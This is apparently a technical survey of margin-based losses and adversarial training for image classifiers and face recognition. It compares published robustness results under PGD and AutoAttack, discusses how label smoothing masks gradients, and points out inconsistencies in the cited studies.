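To isolate the effect of penalising the strongest wrong class, a study would need to compare networks trained with boosted cross-entropy against networks trained with plain cross-entropy, keeping the architecture, augmentation and stopping rule the same. It would need to train each version several times and evaluate the results with AutoAttack. None of the earlier comparisons did this, and no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

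### Margin cross-entropy

The nearest substitute is a different loss, which Zhang and colleagues devised while studying ensembles, groups of networks that answer jointly. They wanted an ensemble whose margin on its worst attacked training image is as large as possible, and they built it by boosting, which trains the members one after another and concentrates each new member on the perturbations that fool the earlier ones. For this they needed a differentiable loss that separates the right class y from a given wrong class k. Their margin cross-entropy is

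L_MCE = CE(z, y) + CE(−z, k)

CE(z, y) is the ordinary cross-entropy for logits z and class y. The second part reverses the sign of every logit, so the class with the lowest logit gets the highest probability, and then trains the network to pick k. In practice, Zhang and colleagues average the second part over all the wrong classes.

They present the loss as pushing wrong logits down, which is true when the wrong classes have equal logits. The gradient of the averaged second part pushes wrong logit k down by 1/(K − 1) − q_k, where K is the number of classes and q is the softmax of the negated logits. This amount is negative for any wrong class already far below the others, so that class's logit is pushed up. If a ten-class model gives 0.5 to the right class, 0.4 to one rival and 0.0125 to each of the other eight, the rival's logit is pushed down by 0.107 and each of the eight is pushed up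 by 0.013. The loss therefore evens out the wrong classes, much as complement entropy does.

Margin cross-entropy's penalty is also weaker than MART's, which would push the same rival class down by 0.4. With ten classes, margin cross-entropy adds at most 1/9 to the push on a wrong logit. The published pseudocode would make this extra part ten times weaker than the formula does, because it averages over all ten classes and then divides by nine again. It isn't clear which version the experiments used.

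Zhang and colleagues added the loss to five existing methods on a WideResNet-34-10. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. GAIRAT assigns weights to the training images, as described below. The scores are accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Original loss | With margin cross-entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 50.13% | 52.07% | +1.94 |
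| TRADES | 51.92% | 52.40% | +0.48 |
| MART | 50.85% | 52.81% | +1.96 |
| AWP | 53.67% | 54.69% | +1.02 |
| GAIRAT | 44.04% | 44.22% | +0.18 |

Every change is positive, and because these are AutoAttack scores, the table is better evidence than most in this literature. The MART row is the most interesting because margin cross-entropy replaced boosted cross-entropy there, so the version without the strongest-rival penalty did better. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Zhang and colleagues also added a second divergence term, computed on the reversed logits.

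In the row for plain adversarial training, the training attack changed along with the loss, so the improvement may come from better training examples. The new attack perturbs inputs to raise margin cross-entropy summed over all wrong classes. Zhang and colleagues also report only one score per model, without the spread between runs.

Some of the benefit seems to come from reducing overfitting, since the loss helped the final checkpoint more than the best one. On ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 0.91 points for the best checkpoint and 2.08 for the final one. On SVHN, the gains were 1.16 and 4.02 points.

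### Separating only the worst rival

One of their ablations comes close to testing whether a loss should single out the strongest wrong class. In one variant, they trained only on the wrong class and perturbation that together gave the highest loss, instead of averaging over all the wrong classes. Accuracy fell to 44.54% under PGD and 68.86% on clean images. Choosing a wrong class at random gave 50.77% under PGD and 82.24% on clean images.

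This variant penalises the strongest rival much more harshly than MART does. For a single rival, the second part of margin cross-entropy pushes down by 1 − q_k, which stays large even when the rival has little probability. If a ten-class model gives 0.98 to the right class and splits the rest evenly, the push is about 0.89, whereas MART's penalty would push by 0.002. The result shows that a constant heavy push on the worst class can wreck training, but it is weak evidence against strongest-rival penalties whose push fades with the rival's probability.

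The ablation also appears to mix up two sets of scores. It lists the full method at 82.06% on clean images and 50.95% under attack, but elsewhere those are the scores for plain adversarial training, and the full method scores 81.13% and 51.86%. The collapse of the worst-rival variant is too large for this to matter, but smaller differences in the ablation are hard to interpret.

A control in the same set of experiments doubled the ordinary loss and scored 50.87%, so a larger loss does not help by itself. MART's penalty acts as a second copy of cross-entropy when one wrong class dominates the other wrong classes. Any benefit from the penalty therefore has to come from doubling the loss for some images and not for others.

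Zhang and colleagues evaluated the ensembles themselves only with 20-step PGD. Five boosted ResNet-18s reached 54.42% accuracy under this attack, against 52.32% for a single ResNet-152 of about the same total size. An earlier boosting method that used ordinary cross-entropy reached 53.28% when it initialised each new member in the same way. The two boosting methods differ in more than the loss, so the most this comparison can attribute to margin cross-entropy is the 1.14-point gap, which might be different under AutoAttack.

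### Penalising the worst member of an ensemble

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, brought the penalty −log(1 − p) back in a narrower role. Their method, iGAT (interactive global adversarial training), fine-tunes an existing ensemble. If h_i^j is the probability that member j gives to class i, the penalty is

L_R = −δ · log(1 − max over i and j of h_i^j)

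The switch δ is 1 when the ensemble as a whole gives the wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike MART, which penalises a rival on every image, this penalty applies only when the ensemble is wrong. It acts on the highest probability that any member gives to any wrong class.

The printed formula, however, takes the maximum over all classes, including the correct one. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, one of three members gives "cat" 0.8, while the other two give "dog" 0.75 and 0.7 and outvote it. The formula would penalise the 0.8, the only correct answer in the group. Deng and Mu describe the term as acting on the most incorrectly predicted class, so they evidently meant it to penalise the 0.75.

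The other half of iGAT is a rule for distributing training examples among the ensemble's members. The examples come from an attack on the whole ensemble. Each goes to one member chosen at random, with better odds for members that already give the right class a high probability. With eight members, the top-ranked one receives the example about half the time.

Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four existing ensemble defences, each of which averages the outputs of eight small ResNet-20 networks. The scores are mean accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs.

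| Ensemble defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.53% → 40.36% | 17.37% → 17.88% |
| DVERGE | 39.20% → 39.48% | 17.27% → 18.59% |
| SoE | 32.68% → 34.50% | 15.90% → 16.16% |
| CLDL | 37.04% → 37.14% | 15.52% → 14.36% |

Seven of the eight results improve, but only the gain for ADP on CIFAR-10 is large. These scores reflect the combined effect of the penalty and the sharing rule. Deng and Mu separated their effects only for ADP on CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of PGD. The original ensemble scored 39.63%, iGAT without the penalty scored 42.32%, and the full method scored 46.25%. On that evidence, the penalty contributes more than half of the improvement.

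The sharing rule seems to matter just as much, since the full method scored 42.60% when examples were shared out at random. Each part adds little without the other. The total gain also shrinks from 6.6 points under PGD to 4.8 under AutoAttack, and nobody has reported how much of the penalty's 3.9-point gain remains under AutoAttack.

The best of these ensembles is less robust than a single larger network with plain adversarial training. A ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained this way scored 44.90% under AutoAttack. iGAT improves a weak family of defences, so its results don't show that the penalty would help a strong model.

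### Using the margin to weight training images

Since part of MART's effect is to weight some images more heavily than others, a designer could drop the penalty and set the weights directly. GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) does this with a rough estimate of the input margin. It counts the PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify each training image and gives more weight to images that need fewer steps.

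GAIRAT scores much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT scored 54.81% under PGD, almost six points above plain adversarial training, but 33.35% under AutoAttack, more than eleven points below it. The wide network fell from 58.74% to 40.30%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop, from 58.97% to 44.04%, and both groups suspected obfuscated gradients.

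Wang and colleagues blamed the step count. It can take only a few values, and it depends on the route the attack happens to follow. In one case plain PGD stalled after about 14 steps and was still stuck when it reached its limit of 50, so the image was counted as needing 50 steps and GAIRAT would have treated it as safe. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the model on the same image in about 15 steps. Their alternative, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), uses the probability margin on the attacked image, PM, and sets each image's weight in proportion to

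sigmoid(−γ(PM − β)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

They combined these weights with plain adversarial training and with TRADES. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-32-10, PGD | WideResNet-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.91% | 44.90% | 49.43% | 48.46% |
| Plain with MAIL | 55.25% | 44.22% | 58.86% | 47.10% |
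| TRADES | 52.66% | 48.10% | 54.88% | 53.40% |
| TRADES with MAIL | 53.68% | 50.60% | 57.40% | 53.90% |

MAIL avoids GAIRAT's collapse, but when combined with plain adversarial training it still gains six to nine points under PGD and drops slightly under AutoAttack. A better measure of the margin therefore didn't solve the problem, which suggests that the weighting itself is part of the cause.

For plain adversarial training, Wang and colleagues used γ = 10 and β = −0.5. With these settings, an attacked image on the decision boundary (a margin of zero) counts about one seventy-fifth as much as one misclassified by a margin of 0.5. Training therefore gives very little weight to attacked images that the model only narrowly classifies correctly, and a stronger attack can make the model misclassify them. For TRADES, they used γ = 2 and β = 0, so the image on the boundary counts about two-thirds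 as much as the misclassified one. TRADES also keeps an unweighted cross-entropy term on every clean image.

With those milder weights, MAIL raised TRADES's accuracy on ResNet-18 by 2.50 points under AutoAttack but lowered it by 2.16 points on clean images. On the wide network, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.50 points, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.37, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.36 points. Adding MAIL to MART on ResNet-18 lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.40% to 47.20%.

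## Maximum-margin training, smoothed labels and misleading gradients

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training tries to widen each training image's input margin, which GAIRAT only estimates. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts from a weakness of ordinary adversarial training, which attacks every image with the same budget. If an image's input margin is 3/255 and the budget is 8/255, a training step lowers the loss at a point well past the decision boundary, and this may not move the boundary outwards.

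They saw signs of this when they measured perturbations by Euclidean length. Of the 500 training images they sampled, 37.8% still had margins below 0.05 after training with a fixed budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Fixed-budget training also failed at an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255, where the network classified only 10.90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, about the rate of random guessing. Growing the budget gradually from zero raised accuracy on clean images to 58.36%.

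### Training at the decision boundary

MMA training minimises

Σ_correct max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β Σ_wrong CE(x)

where d(x) is the input margin of a correctly classified image and CE(x) is the cross-entropy of a misclassified one. Once an image's margin reaches d_max, widening it further earns nothing.

No formula gives d(x) for a deep network, but Ding and colleagues proved that training can increase it by lowering a loss at the nearest point on the boundary. Let L be the strongest rival's logit minus the right answer's. In one dimension, the boundary is where L reaches zero, and changing a weight θ moves it at the rate

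∂d/∂θ = −(∂L/∂θ) / (∂L/∂δ)

where δ is the perturbation. If L rises by 0.5 for each step on the 0–255 pixel scale, lowering L by 1 at the boundary moves the boundary out by about two steps.

Each training batch goes through four steps:

1. The network classifies the clean images. Those it gets wrong contribute ordinary cross-entropy.
2. For each remaining image, PGD looks for an adversarial example, using the image's margin from the previous epoch as the budget.
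3. A bisection search along the line through the clean image and the attacked one finds where the loss crosses zero. The distance to that point is the new estimate of the margin.
4. If the estimate is below d_max, the network trains on that point with weight 2/3. The clean image has weight 1/3.

The search uses a smooth version of L, log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j) − z_y, which is zero when the right class's probability is exactly 0.5. If only one wrong class has a significant probability, that point is on the decision boundary. But if nine wrong classes share the other 0.5 equally, the right class still has a logit margin of 2.20, and the true boundary is further out. The search therefore underestimates the margin most when the wrong classes are equally likely.

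Ding and colleagues added the clean images because without them the loss became so flat around each image that the boundary was hard to find with PGD. A network trained without them, with d_max at 32/255, scored 53.70% under direct PGD attacks at 8/255 but 46.31% once attacks transferred from other models were included. With the clean images, the gap fell from 7.39 points to 3.02. Such a gap is a symptom of gradient masking, but Ding and colleagues thought masking unlikely because, on 100 test images, the gradient-free attack SPSA never succeeded where PGD had failed.

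The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all 320 PGD attacks. Ten of the attacks are run directly on the model, and the rest are transferred from 31 other models.

| Training | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
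| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES (downloaded model) | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

At the usual budget, the better MMA network is only 0.71 points ahead of fixed-budget training and well behind TRADES. Its main advantage is at larger budgets, where it is more accurate than a network trained at 8/255. It also avoids the heavy loss of clean accuracy that comes from training at 16/255.

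### Smoothed labels

An ordinary training label gives the right class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Label smoothing changes these to 1 − s and s/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes and s is the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and s = 0.5, the right class's target is 0.5 and each wrong class's is about 0.056.

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the logit margin grows, but with these smoothed labels it is lowest at a margin of log 9, or 2.20, and any unevenness in the wrong classes' probabilities raises it. Label smoothing therefore favours spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes, as complement entropy does, but it also limits confidence in the right class.

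MMA training may have a similar effect, though less directly. Suppose the boundaries with three wrong classes are 2, 5 and 9 pixel steps from an image. Training pushes back the nearest boundary until it is as far away as the second, then has to push back both. Ma and colleagues argue that eventually all the boundaries are equally far away and the wrong classes are about equally probable. They infer this from how the method works. But equal distances don't guarantee equal probabilities, because a class with a low score may gain quickly on the correct class as the pixels change.

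The early case for smoothing as a defence used a linear approximation. If logits vary linearly with the pixels, wrong class j overtakes the right class y once the ℓ∞ budget reaches

(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that smoothing makes a model more robust by shrinking the gradient gap, the denominator of this fraction. But smoothing also brings the logits closer together, which shrinks the numerator. If both shrink by the same factor, the model is as hard to attack as before.

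*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that models trained with smoothing withstood most gradient-based attacks and outscored most accepted defences, but concluded that this robustness was not stable. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) reported that positive smoothing lowered the success rate of FGSM on almost all the models tested, and that negative smoothing could protect models even more. Negative smoothing sets the wrong classes' targets below zero, which pushes the model towards more confidence. Since opposite changes to the labels both appear to help, the apparent robustness is more likely due to weak attacks than to wider input margins.

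### How one half of the loss can mislead an attack

Ma and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss that attackers use. An attack on the logit margin increases z_max − z_y, where z_max is the strongest rival's logit and z_y is the correct class's logit. It can raise z_max or lower z_y. The margin's gradient is the sum of the gradients for these two changes, and when they point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the attack's direction. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one dominates and sends the attack in a poor direction.

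Their example has a single input value, x, and two classes. The input starts at x = 0, the right answer is class 1, and the attacker may move x by up to 2 either way. They drew it as curves, and these illustrative values have the same shape:

| | x = −2 | x = 0 | x = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right class, z₁ | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Rival, z₂ | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Attack loss, z₂ − z₁ | 0.6 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

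Suppose that at x = 0 the correct class's logit has a slope of −1 and the rival's has a slope of −0.2. The attack loss is the rival's logit minus the correct class's, so its slope is +0.8. A gradient attack therefore increases x and ends at x = +2, where the model still predicts the correct class. The adversarial example is at x = −2, and an attack that maximised only the rival's logit would have found it.

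The successful attack leaves the right class with a higher score than it had at the start. Ma and colleagues saw the same thing in a real network trained with adversarial interpolation, a defence that uses smoothed labels. The attack loss stayed flat in the direction that lowered the right class's logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction.

Label smoothing could produce this imbalance because it trains the network to give the wrong classes uniform scores. Ma and colleagues suggest that these scores then change little when the pixels change, so the gradient for lowering the right class's score dominates.

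To measure the effect, they defined the gradient imbalance ratio, which they compute as follows:

1. For each pixel value, take the gradient of z_max and the gradient of −z_y.
2. Keep only the pixel values where the two have opposite signs.
3. Add up the size of the combined gradient over the values where z_max dominates, and call the total r₁. Do the same where −z_y dominates, and call that total r₂.
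4. Divide the larger total by the smaller.

For example, suppose the two gradients have the paired values (0.3, −0.1), (−0.1, 0.5), (0.2, −0.6) and (0.4, 0.2) at four pixel values. The last pair has matching signs, so it is left out. Then r₁ is 0.2, r₂ is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 means neither aim dominates overall. Ma and colleagues average the ratio over 1,000 test images to score a model.

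### The margin decomposition attack

To remedy this, the margin decomposition attack pursues the two aims separately before combining them. It runs for 100 steps from a random starting point. For the first 20 steps, it only raises z_max or only lowers z_y, switching between the two at each restart. It then attacks the full margin for the remaining 80 steps.

Both stages start with a step of twice the budget, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and gradually shrink the step to zero. A multi-targeted version replaces z_max with the logit of each wrong class in turn.

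The order of the stages matters. Against the adversarial interpolation model, the attack succeeded on 45.18% of images with both stages, on 44.53% with the first stage alone and on 43.17% with the order reversed. The first stage therefore accounts for most of the attack's success, before the attack uses the full margin.

Ma and colleagues also built an ensemble by modifying AutoAttack. They replaced its multi-targeted attack on the difference of logits ratio with the multi-targeted version of their own attack, and replaced Square Attack with the untargeted version. They tested 17 published defences on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table shows the six that they judged to have imbalanced gradients, with plain adversarial training for comparison. "Best baseline" is the strongest of four existing untargeted attacks, including PGD.

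| Defence | PGD | Best baseline | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack | Their ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 36.46% | 36.55% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 36.65% | 36.25% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 36.61% | 36.48% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 34.19% | 33.84% |
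| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 47.96% | 46.39% | 43.82% | 41.51% | 41.34% |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 19.36% | 17.32% | 16.55% | 16.51% |
| Plain adversarial training | 45.32% | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% | 44.45% |

The first three defences use label smoothing, and their accuracy is 25 to 37 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Sensible adversarial training stops perturbing a training image once the loss reaches a threshold, much as MMA training stops at the decision boundary. JARN-AT1 trains the network's input gradients to resemble natural images.

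MMA training beats plain adversarial training by 2.64 points under PGD and trails it by 2.94 under AutoAttack. The comparison is unfair to MMA because its network is much narrower. A fairer test would run AutoAttack on the fixed-budget network that Ding and colleagues trained with the same architecture. Even so, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for a further 5.67% of test images compared with Ding and colleagues' own 320 attacks. Those attacks all used PGD on either the cross-entropy or the logit margin, so adding more of them couldn't correct a flaw in the losses.

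### How much the new attack adds

Six of the 17 defences count as imbalanced because they lost more than 2 points beyond the best baseline, but that cut-off is arbitrary. It includes JARN-AT1, which lost 2.04 points, and excludes dynamic adversarial training, which lost 1.96.

AutoAttack had also already exposed most of the problem. It reduced accuracy further than the untargeted margin decomposition attack did on all 17 defences, though it combines four attacks and takes more compute. Replacing two of its parts lowered accuracy by at most another 0.40 points, and by 0.17 for MMA. The work on margin decomposition mainly contributes an explanation of why PGD fails and a better single attack for people who don't have the compute to run an ensemble.

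The new attack differs from the PGD baseline in step size as well as loss, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss. PGD moved by a fixed 0.8/255 per step, while the new attack started at 16/255, and larger first steps made it clearly stronger. Ma and colleagues varied the length of the first stage from 5 to 50 steps, but didn't test zero steps with the same large step sizes, which would show how much splitting the loss contributes. There is separate evidence that the loss matters, since 20-step PGD on z_max alone beat 20-step PGD on the full margin against the four models with the most imbalanced gradients.

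The imbalance ratio is not a reliable warning sign either. MART has a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training or JARN-AT1, yet under the margin decomposition attack it is about 12 points more robust than the first and 34 points more robust than the second. Ma and colleagues explain that the ratio describes the gradients only where an attack starts, and an attack can escape the imbalance after a few steps.

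The standard checks for gradient masking did not detect the problem when Ma and colleagues ran them on the four defences at the top of the table. PGD beat a one-step attack, unbounded attacks always succeeded, and sampling 100,000 random points per image found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. The gradient-free SPSA attack and attacks transferred from undefended models were also weaker than PGD.

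SPSA failed because it estimates the gradient of the same misleading loss. When Ma and colleagues ran it with their two-stage loss, its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% against adversarial interpolation and from 28.2% to 45.6% against feature scattering. This weakens the reassurance Ding and colleagues drew from SPSA, since a gradient-free attack still depends on the loss it uses.

### Smoothing with and without adversarial training

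The defences in that comparison differ in many ways, so Ma and colleagues also tested smoothing by itself. They trained the same wide network with a smoothing strength of 0.5 and with no smoothing.

| Training | One-step attack | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
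| Adversarial with smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Without adversarial training, smoothing appears to protect a tenth of the images from PGD, but none survive the stronger attack. With adversarial training, it raises the PGD score by 5.83 points and lowers the score under the stronger attack by 0.16. That is 16 images out of 10,000, too few to show that smoothing did harm. (Ma and colleagues' text puts the decrease at 1%, which doesn't match their table.)

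Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Guidance Through Surrogate* by designing a deliberately fake defence, Mask-AT. It adds random noise of up to six times the budget to each training image, takes one FGSM step and clips the result back to the budget. If the step is the size of the budget, the gradient doesn't affect about two-thirds of the pixel values, because the noise has already moved them too far for one step to bring them back within the budget. The network therefore trains largely on random noise.

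Without smoothing, this training gave a ResNet-18 no protection from PGD. Raising the smoothing to 0.75 lifted its accuracy under 20-step PGD to around 75%.

Naseer and colleagues attributed the masking to smaller training gradients, and claimed that smoothing always makes them smaller. But smoothing can increase a gradient's magnitude. If the right class has a probability of 0.9, its gradient is −0.1 with ordinary labels and +0.4 with smoothing of 0.5, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the derivation.

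### An attack guided by a second model

To expose the masking, Naseer and colleagues built the guided projected gradient attack, which borrows directions from a surrogate, a second model trained without masking. Let f be the defended model's logits for the clean image, and f′ and h′ the defended model's and the surrogate's logits for the attacked image. One part of the loss is

ℓ_dir = −log [ exp(cos(f′, h′)) / (exp(cos(f′, h′)) + exp(cos(f′, f))) ]

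where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Lowering it turns the defended model's output towards the surrogate's and away from its own original answer. The other part multiplies the two models' logits class by class, divides by the length of f′ and computes the cross-entropy of the result. The attack raises this cross-entropy minus ℓ_dir.

Unlike a transfer attack, which computes the whole perturbation on the second model, the guided attack follows gradients through both.

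The table shows accuracy for wide networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. All five used smoothing of 0.5 or more. Adversarial mixup blends clean and attacked images and their labels.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.2% | 46.8% | 44.7% |
| TRADES | 86.0% | 53.1% | 51.9% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 68.6% | 40.9% |
| Adversarial mixup | 93.2% | 70.4% | 46.4% |
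| Mask-AT | 93.4% | 72.9% | 29.7% |

Mask-AT's accuracy fell from 41.2% after 10 steps of the guided attack to 34.7% after 20 and 29.7% after 50, so its true accuracy under attack is probably even lower. On CIFAR-100, the guided attack reduced the last three defences to less than 2% accuracy.

Naseer and colleagues' attack ran in 87 minutes on CIFAR-10, while AutoAttack took more than 11 hours. They describe it as equal to AutoAttack, but it left feature scattering with 40.9% accuracy, while AutoAttack left what appears to be the same published model with 36.65% in Ma and colleagues' tests. The faster attack is better suited to detecting gradient masking than to giving a final score.

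The two teams disagree about how much masking remains when smoothing is combined with multi-step adversarial training. Ma and colleagues measured a gap of 6.61 points between PGD and a stronger attack, while Naseer and colleagues measured only 2.1 points and found that masking mostly disappeared. They used different training recipes and attacks, which may explain the disagreement.

The two studies agree much more closely on accuracy under the stronger attacks, which heavy smoothing changed too little to matter much. Plain adversarial training lost 0.16 points in one study and gained 0.7 in the other, and TRADES fell from 52.8% to 51.9%.

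### Where softer labels help

Milder smoothing seems to bring a small real gain. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of smoothing while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed, and measured robustness with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Smoothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.51% | 48.76% | 49.20% | 49.24% | 48.83% |
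| WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19% | 52.74% | 53.00% | 52.70% | 52.71% |

Every network trained with smoothed labels beats its unsmoothed counterpart, by up to 0.73 points for the small network and 0.81 for the wide one, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing brings the model's confidence closer to its real accuracy, but they recommend careful testing because it can mask gradients.

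Other training choices can outweigh or erase the gain from label smoothing. Reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.0005 to 0.0002 lowered the wide network's score by 3.47 points. On a deeper network with a smoother activation function, label smoothing of 0.1 raised the score by only 0.02 points, and smoothing of 0.2 lowered it by 0.25.

Other soft labels depend on the image. In knowledge distillation, a model learns partly from the class probabilities predicted by a second network, the teacher. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) uses a running average of the model itself as the teacher and relies on it more as training goes on. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also refines labels with the model's own predictions. Both report better robustness and reduced robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy that early stopping avoids.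 *Soften to Defend* included AutoAttack in its tests.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation that conflicts with the idea of suppressing the strongest rival class. Some features, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks, belong to more than one class. Wheels help the model tell an automobile from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck", which training with ordinary labels penalises. Wei and colleagues propose that the model learns such shared features early in adversarial training and later drops them to reduce its training loss further.

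Their measurements fit this account. They scored how much a network under attack relies on the same features for different classes. Between the network's most robust point and the end of training, the score fell from 25.6 to 9.0 and robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. With distillation, neither changed much. This evidence is correlational, since they didn't add or remove shared features to test the effect on robustness.

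They also cite a result in which distillation raised robust accuracy from 41% to 48%. The 41% looks like a score from the end of training. If so, early stopping alone might recover most of the gain.

Wei and colleagues back the idea with a model of three classes that can be solved exactly. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. All the features present in an image have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training minimises the strongest rival's logit minus the right answer's under attack. Working through the averages, training keeps the classes' own features at any budget below μ/2, but drops the shared ones once the budget passes

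ε₀ = (μ − σ/√π) / 2

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the shared features disappear at an attack budget of 0.36, although keeping them would still improve accuracy under attack. Label smoothing raises the budget at which they disappear.

The proof doesn't show whether uniform smoothing would work as well as a teacher on real images, because its three classes are interchangeable and give a teacher no basis for favouring one wrong class over another. On CIFAR-10, a teacher can give an automobile's label more "truck" than "frog", while uniform smoothing and complement entropy both push the probabilities of those two wrong classes towards equality.

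## Margins between embeddings in face recognition and image–text matching

A face recognition system has to recognise people who don't appear in its training data, so it can't keep a separate score for each person, as a classifier with a fixed list of classes does. Instead, a network turns every image into a vector, called its embedding, and the system chooses the candidate with the nearest embedding as the match. A match is wrong when that embedding belongs to someone else. Many systems rescale embeddings to length 1. The squared distance between two embeddings is then 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the nearest candidate is also the one with the highest cosine.

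### The triplet loss

A common way to train such a network uses three images at a time: an anchor a, a positive p that shows the same person, and a negative n that shows someone else. With d for distance and m for the required margin, the triplet loss is

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Suppose m is 0.2, the positive is 0.5 from the anchor and the negative is 0.6. The match is right, but the loss is 0.1 because the positive is closer by only 0.1, half the required margin. If training moves the negative out to 0.8, the loss falls to zero and the triplet stops affecting the network.

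If each candidate's score is its negative distance from the anchor a, then d(a, n) − d(a, p) is the logit margin between the match p and a single non-match n. Like other margins between outputs, it doesn't limit how far a small change in the pixels can move an embedding, so several defences include an attacked image in the triplet.

### Triplet embedding regularisation for faces

Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, considered an attacker who wants to pass for somebody else. Their regulariser, MTER, alternates between two optimisation steps:

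1. Take a source image x_s and a target image x_t of a different person. Search within the budget for a perturbation δ that minimises ‖E(x_s + δ) − E(x_t)‖², where E gives the unit-length embedding.
2. Update the network to lower its ordinary classification loss plus max(0, m + ‖E(x_s + δ) − E(x_s)‖² − ‖E(x_s + δ) − E(x_t)‖²).

The attacked image is the anchor, its clean version is the positive, and the target is the negative. Zhong and Deng pair people at random instead of searching for look-alikes, because the attack turns easy pairs into hard ones.

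For unit-length embeddings and a margin m, the penalty is zero when the attacked image's cosine similarity to its clean version exceeds its cosine similarity to the target by at least m/2. If the two people's embeddings are at right angles and the attack rotates one directly towards the other, the penalty stays at zero for rotations of up to about 41 degrees with a margin of 0.2, but only 15 degrees with a margin of 1.4.

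The networks were fine-tuned on three collections of celebrity photographs. The margin was 0.2 for CASIA-WebFace (490,000 images of 10,575 people), 1.2 for VGGFace2 (3.31 million images of 9,131 people) and 1.4 for MS1M (3.8 million images of 85,164 people). All the networks had already been trained with ArcFace, a face recognition loss that requires a margin between angles.

For the test, Zhong and Deng tried to disguise each of 13,233 other photographs as each of five target people. Their feature attack repeats the first training step and succeeds if the distance to the target falls below the system's threshold for accepting a match. They set that threshold so that the system wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people. The feature attack is aimed directly at the distance that decides the match, whereas their label attack raises the classifier's score for whichever training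 identity the network assigns to the target. The label attack succeeds if the attacker's image receives the same label.

The table gives hit rates, so lower is better. The comparison networks were trained on images from the same kind of feature attack, but without the triplet term.

| Training set and fine-tuning | Feature attack, ε = 5/255 | Feature attack, ε = 10/255 | Label attack, ε = 10/255 |
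|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, none | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| CASIA-WebFace, attacked images | 5.7% | 49.5% | 0.8% |
| CASIA-WebFace, MTER | 3.5% | 27.4% | 0.1% |
| VGGFace2, none | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGGFace2, attacked images | 5.5% | 63.8% | 0.1% |
| VGGFace2, MTER | 6.1% | 35.6% | 0.1% |
| MS1M, none | 100.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| MS1M, attacked images | 20.1% | 62.6% | 0.1% |
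| MS1M, MTER | 7.9% | 61.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the protection at the smaller budget comes from training on attacked images. At the larger budget, the triplet term removes a further 22 to 28 points on two of the training sets but almost none on MS1M. The largest drop in ordinary recognition is 0.8 points, on a set of face videos.

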